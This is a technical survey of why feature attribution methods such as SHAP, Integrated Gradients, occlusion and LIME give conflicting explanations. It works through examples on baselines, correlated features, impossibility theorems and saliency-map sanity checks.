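| Occlusion | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| SHAP | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Removing either feature takes the product from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each feature a score of 1, equal to the whole prediction, and the scores add up to 2. In the capped sum, either feature alone is enough to keep the output at 1, so occlusion gives both features a score of 0, even though together they produced the entire output. The gradient gives the same scores, because at this point the product has a slope of 1 in each direction and the capped sum is flat.

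SHAP averages over the two orders in which the features can be added. The feature added second gets all the credit in the product, and the feature added first gets it all in the capped sum, so each feature averages 0.5 in both cases. Integrated Gradients moves both features from 0 to 1 together and averages the slope with respect to each feature along the way. For the product, this slope rises steadily from 0 to 1, so it averages 0.5. For the capped sum, it is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, which also averages 0.5.

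SHAP and Integrated Gradients therefore account for the whole prediction but give these two models the same attributions. Occlusion gives them different attributions, but the total is wrong for both. A bank would see this error in the total if its model read the same income from two columns, since occlusion could assign no importance to either column.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge et al., 2026) sorts methods by how much of an interaction they count. A pure effect is what a feature adds when it appears alone, a full effect is how much the model's output drops when the feature is removed from the complete input, and a partial effect is the Shapley average. The pure, full and partial effects are 0, 1 and 0.5 for the product, and 1, 0 and 0.5 for the capped sum. The paper's example includes the term 3·x₁·x₂, where x₂ is −1 or 1 with equal probability and x₁ averages zero. When both features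 equal 1, the pure effect of x₁ is 0 and its full effect is 3.

They also prove that if two methods remove features in the same way and measure the same behaviour, any difference in a feature's score is a weighted sum of interactions involving that feature, so without interactions the methods agree. GRANITE uses this result to look for regions of the data where explanations agree. The framework covers only disagreement caused by interactions or by how methods fill in missing features, so it doesn't account for gradients or sampling error.

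The theorem makes some disagreements useful. If SHAP and occlusion both replace missing features with zero and still give a feature different scores, the feature must interact with others. If SHAP instead replaced missing features with the average applicant's values, the difference in scores could come from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey state the general rule that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution.

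In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) measures how much a single SHAP score leaves out. The procedure compares a feature's effect on its own with its effect among the other features of the input, then gives the feature one of six labels. A feature of the product at (1, 1) would count as "amplified" and a feature of the capped sum as "redundant". On eight real datasets, 45 to 57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels. The share depends on the threshold below which Oh treats an effect as irrelevant. In a model of medical insurance, smoking had a large effect on its own, and its interaction with the other features changed sign at a body-mass index of 30.

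### Baselines and paths

Changing the baseline can change an attribution even when the model, input and method stay the same. For x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, 0.5) with the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) with the baseline (1, 0). With (1, 0), x₁ already has its final value, so only x₂ changes along the path to the input and it receives the full attribution. Occlusion and SHAP, which disagreed at the zero baseline, also give (0, 1) with this one. The gradient doesn't use a baseline, so it stays at (1, 1).

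Changing the baseline can have a large effect in real models too. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which the attributions for most features can change sign when a zero baseline is replaced with an average one.

Attributions also depend on the route from the baseline to the input. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) by changing x₁ first and then x₂ gives attributions of (0, 1), because the slope in x₁ is zero while x₂ is zero. Changing x₂ first gives (1, 0), and the straight line used by standard Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, 0.5). Each pair adds up to 1 because the total depends only on the endpoints. Guided Integrated Gradients uses a route that depends on the model's gradients, and Blur Integrated Gradients moves from a blurred image to the sharp one.

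Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that baselines are the main cause of disagreement among methods for neural networks. They first reproduced the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues had found on the COMPAS data. Then they trained a network on 2,000 simulated cases from a known formula:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise

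In this formula, X₂ has an average of 2. Gradient times input, which implicitly uses a baseline of zero, gave X₂ an average score of about 2. Integrated Gradients, with the average case as its baseline, gave it scores centred on zero. When X₂ is exactly 2, gradient times input gives it a large contribution and Integrated Gradients gives it almost none, although both describe the term correctly. The plain gradient gave X₂ a score of about 1 in every case.

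In a larger set of simulations, Koenen and Wright used 12 features with known effects and repeated each setting 200 times. For each feature, they correlated the attributions with the true effects across 1,000 test cases. When they standardised continuous features and gave each category its own column, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and fast approximations of SHAP all tracked the true effects closely. Gradient times input also tracked linear effects closely but was much less reliable for curved ones.

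A variant of LRP with a different conservation rule did badly, and for non-linear effects its scores were sometimes no better than guesses. The rule weights positive and negative contributions differently, and in its extreme form sets every negative contribution to zero.

These simulations also showed that data preparation can set the baseline unintentionally. Standardising subtracts the average from each column, so a baseline of zero means the average case. Dividing each column by its largest absolute value leaves zero where it was, and when the categories of a feature are numbered, zero has no neutral meaning. Methods with a zero baseline did worse under the last two schemes. Using the average as the baseline corrected the problem for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT.

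The evidence that baselines are the main cause is weaker than it looks. When effects are additive, changing the baseline adds a constant to all of a feature's scores, which doesn't change a correlation. The result therefore shows that methods agree on how a feature's contribution varies from case to case, but not that they agree on which feature matters most in one case, which is what most users want to know. The simulated data also had no interactions or correlated features, so it couldn't test whether either causes disagreement.

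In the same simulations, the plain gradient was poor at estimating contributions but good at finding which features mattered at all. Koenen and Wright simulated 20 features, half of them irrelevant, and checked which ones each method ranked in its top ten. For linear effects, the gradient separated the relevant features from the irrelevant ones almost perfectly. This is probably because a relevant feature with an average value contributes nothing relative to the average case, but its slope is still nonzero.

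### Correlated features

The bank example used marginal SHAP, which draws unknown features from the whole dataset, whatever the known ones are. Conditional SHAP draws only values that fit the known ones. The two value functions are

marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

where x_S stands for the known values and X_rest for the unknown features. Papers also call the two versions interventional and observational.

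Suppose the model is f = x₁, so x₂ has no effect on its output. Both features have a standard normal distribution, their correlation is 0.8, and the input is (1, 1). The value functions of marginal and conditional SHAP both give 0 when neither feature is known and 1 when x₁ is known. When only x₂ is known, marginal SHAP's value function gives 0, but conditional SHAP's gives 0.8 because x₁ is usually high when x₂ is high.

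Averaging over the two orders gives:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | ½·(1 + 1) = 1 | ½·(0 + 0) = 0 |
| Conditional SHAP | ½·(1 + 0.2) = 0.6 | ½·(0.8 + 0) = 0.4 |

Conditional SHAP gives 40% of the credit to a feature the model doesn't use. If the input were (1, −1), it would give 1.4 to the feature the model uses and −0.4 to the unused one, so the unused feature would seem to lower the score.

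In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues show the same effect on health records from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Marginal SHAP gave body-mass index no credit because the model did not include it. Conditional SHAP gave it some credit, and gave the other features less than marginal SHAP did.

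Critics of conditional SHAP consider it a serious fault that the method can give credit to a feature that can't affect the model's output. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, as summarised by Sarpong and Commey, recommend marginal SHAP for almost all uses because, they argue, conditional SHAP confuses association with causation.

Marginal SHAP has a different problem. It breaks the correlations between features, so it can run the model on combinations that never occur. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the input (1, 0) is impossible, but marginal SHAP will still use the model's output there. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) identifies these out-of-distribution inputs as an important difference between marginal and conditional SHAP. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional SHAP for risk management because a model's behaviour on such inputs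 can produce implausibly large scores. *Explaining by Removing* also supports conditional SHAP, arguing that its way of removing features is the only one consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious difficulties with both marginal SHAP, which needs predictions for unrealistic inputs, and conditional SHAP, which needs a second model of how the features relate to one another. That second model may be wrong.

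Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose. Marginal SHAP is "true to the model", so it suits a rejected loan applicant who wants to know how the bank's model reached its decision. A biologist who cares about the disease rather than any particular model should use conditional SHAP, which is "true to the data". They tested both cases.

For credit, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, an online lender. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, replaced up to ten of them with their averages in that order, and measured the change in the log-odds of default. Ranking by marginal SHAP lowered the predicted risk much more than ranking by conditional SHAP. The test was bound to favour marginal SHAP, because in a linear model a feature's marginal SHAP value is exactly how much the log-odds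 fall when that feature is set to its average. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature without changing the others.

Chen and colleagues used gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP at every position in the ranking. Part of this advantage depended on the lasso, because conditional SHAP spread credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. When they fitted an elastic net instead, the model already spread its coefficients over correlated genes, so conditional SHAP had less to add.

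The bank may need both versions. Marginal SHAP shows whether its model uses a protected characteristic directly. Conditional SHAP can also give credit to a characteristic the bank left out of the model, if the included features are proxies for it. Chen and colleagues suggest this use but add that a simple correlation analysis can also find proxies.

The software's name alone doesn't identify which version an analyst used. TreeSHAP, the SHAP method for tree models, can fill in features either from a reference dataset or according to the splits the trees learned in training. Sarpong and Commey note that the two settings give different attributions whenever features are correlated.

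### Neighbourhood size and feature granularity

LIME and SmoothGrad describe the model near an input, and the user must choose how near. For LIME, this single parameter can change the result from matching SHAP to matching occlusion. Consider x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), with zero as the absent value. If all four combinations of present and absent features count equally, LIME's coefficients are (0.5, 0.5), the same as SHAP's. If an input's weight falls to a quarter for each feature that LIME hides, the coefficients are (0.8, 0.8). As the weighting becomes more local, they approach (1, 1), the result for occlusion. For the capped sum, the same three settings give 0.5, 0.2 and 0 for each feature.

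SmoothGrad has a similar parameter, the amount of noise added to the input. Sarpong and Commey use the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between 0 and 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1. Averaging the signed slope there over normally distributed noise gives 0.06 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and 0.77 if the standard deviation is 0.5. An analyst could call the feature negligible or important depending on the noise level.

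Granularity is the size of the units that get a score. Suppose x₁ and x₂ in the capped sum are two neighbouring pixels. Occlusion gives each pixel a score of 0, but hiding both as one patch gives the patch a score of 1. With the product, each pixel scores 1 and so does the patch. When features interact like this, the pixels' occlusion scores don't add up to the patch's score. SHAP and Integrated Gradients give each pixel 0.5 in both examples, which adds up to the patch's score of 1.

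### Too few samples

Sampling error, unlike the other causes of disagreement, is a defect. If two runs of the same method with the same settings disagree, at least one of them is inaccurate. Marginal and conditional SHAP estimate different quantities, so more computation won't reconcile their attributions of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.4).

For the product x₁·x₂, a single random order gives SHAP values of (1, 0) or (0, 1) instead of the correct (0.5, 0.5). Averaging 100 random orders leaves a standard error of 0.05, and reducing it to 0.005 takes 10,000 orders. For a linear model, Chen and colleagues found that estimates of conditional SHAP were exact immediately when the features were independent, but converged more slowly as the correlation rose.

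Checking the sum of the scores won't reveal this error. The scores from each order add up to 1, so any average of them does too. KernelSHAP also forces its scores to add up correctly, however few masks it samples. For Integrated Gradients, the sum can reveal approximation error. With 20 steps and the slope taken at the end of each step, the product's features get 0.525 each, and their total of 1.05 instead of 1 shows that the approximation is too coarse. With one step, each feature gets 1, the same as with gradient times input.

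### Contradictory flood maps from one method

*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026) shows how much a single method's result can change with its settings. The study tested occlusion on satellite radar images of floods, in which water usually appears dark. It used about 450 hand-labelled images of 512 by 512 pixels from Sen1Floods11, a collection covering eleven floods. Schlegel and Hänsch trained a U-Net, a common type of network for labelling every pixel, to separate water from background.

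A patch's score is the average drop in the probability of water over the pixels outside the patch that the network originally labelled as water. A positive score means that the patch helped the network recognise water elsewhere, and a negative score means that the network became more confident without it. Excluding the pixels inside the patch keeps their large changes from dominating the score, but the score then doesn't measure how the network recognises water within the patch.

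Schlegel and Hänsch used square patches with sides of 8, 32 and 128 pixels, with and without overlap, and superpixels of similar sizes. Without overlap, these squares need 4,096, 256 and 16 runs of the network per image. The large patches had higher scores, since each one covers a sixteenth of the image, but they often contained both water and land. A large square over a narrow river gives one score for the river and both banks, so the map doesn't show which of them caused it. Small patches and superpixels followed the shape of the water much better. Schlegel and Hänsch also cite an earlier study in which Pihlgren and Främling found that how an image is divided and sampled can matter more than the formula that turns the results into scores.

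For the comparison of replacement schemes, they kept the patches at 32 pixels and changed only what they put in them:

| Replacement | What goes into the patch | Typical map |
|---|---|---|
| Channel minimum | the lowest value in the channel | almost everything positive, land above water |
| Background mean | the average value of land | signs vary with the scene |
| Local random value | one value drawn from a distribution fitted to the surroundings | similar to the background mean, but patchier |
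| Patch from another image | a random patch from the dataset | similar to the background mean, with more contrast |
| Shuffled pixels | the patch's own pixels in random order | strongest along the water's edge |

The lowest value in a radar image looks like water. Filling a patch of land with it creates a false dark spot that changes the network's output, so land appears important almost everywhere. Local random values and patches from other images gave maps similar to those from the background mean, because most of the dataset is land and so most random draws are too. Shuffling keeps the pixel values but destroys their arrangement, which matters most where water meets land.

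The clearest contradiction appeared in scenes with wide rivers. With the background mean, water had positive scores and land had negative ones. With shuffled pixels, the signs were reversed. The network, images and patch size were the same, but an analyst using the background mean would conclude that the river helped the prediction, while one using shuffled pixels would conclude that it hindered it. Each map shows the effect of a different change. Replacing part of a river with land removes evidence of water, whereas shuffling a uniform stretch of water leaves most of that evidence in place.

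Schlegel and Hänsch also report that, with the background mean, water counted against the prediction in images that were almost entirely flooded but in favour of it in scenes with wide rivers. This finding needs more caution than the reversal between replacement schemes, because they sorted the images into five groups partly by the average scores of water and land with the background mean, which built in some difference between the groups. The study is limited to one network and one dataset, and they compared the maps by eye and with histograms, so there is no agreement figure to set against those for other methods.

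To find out which maps were faithful, they ran a deletion test on 44 images with little cloud. They removed patches in order of their score and tracked the Dice score, which measures how well the predicted water overlaps with the labelled water. They had first tried to remove patches by adding random noise, but the network took the noise for water. In the final test they replaced water with the average value of land, and land with the average value of water. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the patches in this test overlapped.)

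Maps made with the channel minimum did poorly. Deleting the patches these maps ranked highest left the Dice score near 0.8, and the score fell sharply only when the deletions reached the water. For the other schemes, the result depended on the scene. With wide rivers, the background mean did well, and the Dice score fell to about 0.3 after the first 30% of deletions, while shuffling did badly. With narrow rivers and small branches, shuffling did better than the background mean. In every case, the maps that ranked water above land did best.

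Schlegel and Hänsch question the good results for shuffling. A 32-pixel patch can cover a narrow river completely, and shuffling it mixes the water with the land on both sides. The map then marks the river as important because its edges have disappeared, and the deletion test can't distinguish this effect from the network's reliance on the water itself.

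## What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can't, in general, show whether increasing a feature would raise a model's output. A positive score for savings therefore doesn't reliably mean that more savings would have helped a rejected loan applicant, though the applicant will probably read it that way.

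### Two models with the same attribution

Consider two models of a single feature z:

f(z) = z

g(z) = z − sin(2πz)/π

The models f and g both output 0 at the baseline z = 0 and 1 at the input z = 1. With only one feature, the sum property requires the attribution to equal the whole change in output, so every method with this property gives z a score of 1 in both models. But at z = 1 the slope of f is +1 and the slope of g is 1 − 2·cos(2π) = −1. Raising z to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 and lowers g to about 0.91. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell whether raising z will raise or lower the output.

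A score of 0 can mislead in the same way. The model k(z) = 0.5 + |z − 0.5| outputs 1 at both z = 0 and z = 1, so its attribution is 0. But k is identical to f from z = 0.5 upwards, so its output also rises when z goes above 1. The attributions of f and k differ only because the models differ near the baseline, which is irrelevant to the applicant's question. The plain gradient is +1 for f, −1 for g and +1 for k, which is correct for small changes in z.

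### The theorem and its conditions

Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who must choose between two hypotheses about how the output responds when one feature moves within a distance δ of its current value. The first might be that the output rises with the feature, and the second that it falls. The user applies some rule to the attribution and has no other information about the model. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the first hypothesis, that the rule accepts it. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the second hypothesis, that the rule rejects the first. The theorem states that

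specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss that ignores the attribution already reaches 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule can do better than random guessing.

The proof works like the example. Suppose the rule rejects "rising" with probability p when the attribution is 1. It is then right about f with probability 1 − p and right about g with probability p. Specificity and sensitivity are worst-case probabilities, so they can't exceed 1 − p and p respectively, and their sum can't exceed 1. For any other pair of hypotheses, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a similar pair of models. They fix each model's behaviour near the input and adjust a straight piece further away until both models have the same attribution.

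The theorem has four conditions:

- The method has the sum property.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. This extends the argument from one feature to many.
- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about.
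- The class of possible models includes functions that follow either hypothesis near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition, but a class of purely linear models does not.

The theorem limits what a user can conclude from attribution methods that have both the sum property and linearity. SHAP has both, and so does Integrated Gradients for sufficiently smooth models. Sarpong and Commey therefore misreport the result when they write that no attribution method can satisfy "a small set of reasonable desiderata" together, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable. The theorem applies to a single method on its own, so it doesn't explain why two methods disagree.

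Because specificity and sensitivity are worst-case measures, a rule could fail the theorem's test and still be right about most models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study an average case, using the models f(x) = a·xⁿ − x with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that at x = 1 the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for 25 to 50% of these models, provided the average of xⁿ over the baseline is between 0.5 and 1. The proof also requires the baseline to average zero, a condition they omit from the statement. With n = 2, the signs differ for 31% of the models when the baseline is split equally between −0.8 and 0.8, but for only 2% when it is always 0.8, which is closer to the input.

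### Recourse and spurious features on eight datasets

The theorem covers two common uses of attributions. One is recourse, where a person wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better result. The other is finding spurious features that a model should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Both require the user to distinguish between two kinds of model behaviour near the input.

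Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which Liu and colleagues interpreted Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. But the theorem as stated covers continuous features, and a trial either applies a criterion or drops it. The example therefore illustrates how people interpret attributions better than it illustrates the theorem.

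To see whether trained models behave better than the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They took 20 test examples per dataset, moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction, and recorded the output. For recourse, the correct answer was whether the output averaged higher above or below the feature's current value. For spurious features, the correct answer was whether the output varied more than in 80% of comparison cases. They then checked how well each method's scores predicted these answers.

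SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Integrated Gradients generally did better with a baseline of each feature's minimum than with zeros, but was often near chance with both. On some tabular tasks, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance, perhaps because networks trained on small tables are simple enough that the slope at one point stays about the same nearby. On images, every method was near chance.

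The test suited methods that measure slopes, since both questions were about small changes. LIME also measured slopes here, because the team fitted it to noisy copies of the raw values instead of switching features on and off. For images, the team scored ten randomly chosen pixels at a time. A single pixel seldom matters much to a prediction, so the poor image results may not apply to larger regions.

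### Eight methods as local approximations

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* gives a more general account of what attributions can and can't describe. It treats eight methods as ways of fitting a linear function to the model around an input. The methods differ in their neighbourhood (the altered inputs used for the fit) and their loss (the measure of error). Squared error compares the outputs of the linear function and the model, while gradient matching compares their slopes.

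| Method | Neighbourhood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME (LIME on raw values) | input plus normal noise | squared error |
| SmoothGrad | input plus normal noise | gradient matching |
| Gradient | input plus vanishingly small noise | gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | input times a random number from 0 to 1 | gradient matching |
| Gradient times input | input times a number just below 1 | gradient matching |
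| LIME | features switched off, LIME's weights | squared error |
| KernelSHAP | features switched off, Shapley weights | squared error |
| Occlusion | one feature at a time | squared error |

Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT don't fit this scheme.

The paper proves a "no free lunch" theorem for such methods. If a linear explanation fits a nonlinear model well in one neighbourhood, there is always another where its error is at least as large as the model's distance from the nearest linear function. For the model g, a line through the point (1, 1) with slope −1 predicts 0.9 at z = 1.1, close to the true 0.91, but at z = 0 it predicts 2 instead of 0. A line through the same point with slope +1 is exact at z = 0 but wrong at z = 1.1. The theorem guarantees only that an explanation fails somewhere, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues show that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail right around the input.

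The paper proposes choosing a method by whether it recovers a linear model exactly. The bank's score has weights of 3 and 1. The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return those weights, so the paper recommends them for continuous features. The other five return each weight times the applicant's value for that feature (3 and 4). For features that can only be 0 or 1, slopes have no meaning, and the paper recommends LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion. None of the eight methods is suitable for features with several discrete values, such as a number of children. Switching between two values can miss what happens between them. For example, sin(πz) is 0 at both z = 0 and z = 1, so switching between these values shows no effect, although the slope at z = 1 is −π.

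This rule assumes that the user wants the weights, but (3, 4) is just as correct if the user wants a comparison with a baseline of zero. A method that recovers a linear model's weights can still explain a nonlinear model poorly.

The choice of neighbourhood also affects tests of explanations. For a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 national statistics, the paper altered the features each method ranked lowest, which should barely change the prediction. When the test replaced these features with zero, the five methods that scale the input or switch features off did best. When it added noise instead, SmoothGrad and the gradient did best.

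### Shapley values that misrank features

Huang and Marques-Silva raised a separate objection to Shapley values in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They showed that even exact Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, so better sampling won't fix the problem. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values fix the prediction, whatever values the others take.

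Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, illustrate the problem with a model of two features that can each be 0 or 1:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the input (1, 1), x₁ alone fixes the output at 1, whatever x₂ is. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Revealing x₁ first raises the expected output to 1, and x₂ then adds nothing. Revealing x₂ first raises it to 1.25, and x₁ then lowers it to 1. SHAP averages each feature's steps over the two orders, which gives x₁ a value of (0.25 − 0.25)/2 = 0 and x₂ a value of (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25. Switching between marginal and conditional SHAP wouldn't change these values, because the features are independent.

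A person's Shapley values can also change when the model's predictions change only for other kinds of people. *Explainability is Not a Game*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024, describes a model that predicts how many activities a student will take up. It predicts one activity for every honours student, whatever their subject or background. For an honours student in the sciences, honours status gets a SHAP score of 0. If the predictions for arts students outside the honours programme change from 4 and 7 activities to 2 and 3, that score rises to 0.28, even though the predictions for honours students stay the same.

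In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, an earlier version of the same article, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) counted how often such errors occur across all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input in 61.7% of the functions, but this happened in only 10% of the roughly one million combinations of function and input. An irrelevant feature ranked first in 0.16% of the combinations. These rates may not carry over to trained classifiers, which aren't a random draw from all possible functions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misranking can occur with any number of yes-or-no features, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the result to smooth regression models.

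How serious the objection is depends on what the reader takes a score to mean. In the two-feature model, learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output when x₁ is unknown, and SHAP measures that increase. But a user who reads x₁'s score of 0 as "this feature doesn't matter" will be wrong, because setting x₁ to 0 would change the output from 1 to 1.5, while changing x₂ would do nothing.

Marques-Silva and Huang concluded in 2023 that Shapley values for explanation were "fundamentally flawed". *The Explanation Game -- Rekindled* (2025) narrows this criticism, attributing the flaws solely to the value function and keeping the Shapley formula. Létoffé and colleagues describe a replacement value function based on whether the known features are enough to determine the prediction. If sets that are enough have a value of 1 and all others have a value of 0, the Shapley values in the example become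 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. This corrects the ranking, but the scores no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and they can't show whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

A blog post, *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, defends methods such as SHAP more generally. It uses the term "explainability perfectionism" for rejecting these methods because nobody has perfectly defined what they should measure, and accepts such criticisms mainly as guidance for research. This is a fair answer to demands for a perfect definition, but it doesn't address the counterexamples, in which SHAP follows its own definition and still misleads the user.

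### What a user can still find out

Attributions can still be useful despite these results. For f and g, the score of 1 correctly measures how much the output changed between the baseline and the input. It is unreliable only for predicting how the output would respond to further changes in the input.

Knowing more about the model can also make an attribution informative. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) finds that under weak assumptions about the model, users learn nothing more about it from common methods than from the prediction itself, but that these methods become informative if the model is known to be simple or robust. Suppose the slope of a one-feature model varies by at most 0.2 between z = 0 and z = 1. An attribution of 1 then means that the slope at z = 1 is between 0.8 and 1.2, which rules out g, whose slope runs from −1 to 3. Limiting only how steep the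 model can be isn't enough, because Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem still holds under such a limit.

A user who can run the model can often skip the attribution. Running f and g at z = 1.1 shows which one rises. The bank can enter another 10,000 dollars of savings and read the new score.

Bilodeau and colleagues analyse this approach for spurious features, using a test that runs the model at random points near the input and flags a feature if the output changes at any of them. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, the feature varies by up to 0.05, and the user wants to catch any change of at least 0.01. By their formula, each point has a 40% chance of revealing the change, so five points reveal it with probability 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92. For ten features that vary together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the chance per point falls to 0.4¹⁰, and they estimate that detecting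 the change 90% of the time takes about 20,000 runs.

The formula underestimates the number of runs needed when the change occurs only at the edge of the range. The chance that a random point detects the change is then 20% for one feature and 0.2¹⁰ for ten, so 90% detection takes 11 runs for one feature and more than 20 million for ten. Direct queries therefore need few runs for a question about one or two features, but random search quickly becomes impractical when many features have to change together.

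## Control tests where the right answer is known

On a real task nobody knows the correct attribution, so researchers build cases in which they know at least part of it. The easiest case to build is a random attribution, which contains no information about the model, so a good test should rank it last. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) included a random attribution in its comparison of ten methods. In some settings the random attribution ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a variant of LRP, though by small margins. Either those maps were hardly better than noise, or the test failed to distinguish them from noise.

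Another easy control is to run the same attribution method on a copy of the network with random weights. If the map looks the same as before, it can't describe anything the trained network learned.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two tests. The first starts with a trained network and its saliency map for one image. The experimenter replaces the last layer's weights with random numbers, computes the map again, and measures how similar it is to the original. The experimenter then does the same with the layer below randomised too, and so on down to the input, until no trained weights remain. A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact.

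Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, a large image classifier, which they randomised in 17 steps, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation did not, however much of the network was randomised. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero as it moves back through the layers, which gives sharp, attractive maps. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies these maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed the test.

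The second test randomises the data. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 0 might have the label 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about digits, so it does no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels, using the same test images. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation's maps changed somewhat, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a person could easily have mistaken them for sensible explanations.

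In both tests, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of the bird or digit, but the signs of the scores changed. The outline remains because both methods multiply by the input. If the bank's two weights were random draws from the same normal distribution, gradient times input would still rank years in the job above savings 84% of the time for the applicant with x = (1, 4), because 4 is larger than 1. Similarly, a white digit on a black background stands out whatever the network has learned, because every black pixel gets a score of zero.

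The gradient of an untrained network can also trace outlines. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for a network with a single convolutional filter of 3 by 3 pixels. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nine filter positions around it are active. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is constant there and changes along edges. The resulting map resembles the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no model.

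### Disputes over the verdicts

Whether Integrated Gradients passes depends on whether the experimenter keeps the signs of the scores. When Adebayo and colleagues ranked pixels by absolute score, the maps stayed similar as they randomised the network. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. The problem therefore affects analysts who look at heat maps of absolute values, but may not affect those who use signed scores. The result also depends on the similarity measure. On the structural similarity index (SSIM), a common measure of how alike two images look, Grad-CAM's curve for Inception v3 lay near the top with those of the two methods that failed.

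Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result of a sanity check depends on the task. When a digit is the only object in an image, an untrained network may respond to it because nothing else is there. A trained network should respond to it too, so two similar maps could both be right. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, each image showed two small photos side by side from different groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photo from the first group. Both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both photos for the untrained one.

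So Guided Backpropagation can respond to training, at least when a network is trained to ignore one of two objects. The evidence is example maps judged by eye, so it doesn't show how often this happens. It also doesn't overturn the original finding for ordinary photos, where an analyst can't tell whether a Guided Backpropagation map reflects training. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the test but think the test may be too weak to separate methods, since both methods pass on their tasks.

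Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, identify two more problems. The first is that noise gets an excellent score. SSIM contains the factor

(2·σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. For identical maps the factor is 1. For two unrelated noise maps the covariance is zero, and with variances of 1 and C = 0.01 the factor is 0.005. A method that returned random numbers would therefore seem extremely sensitive to the model. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

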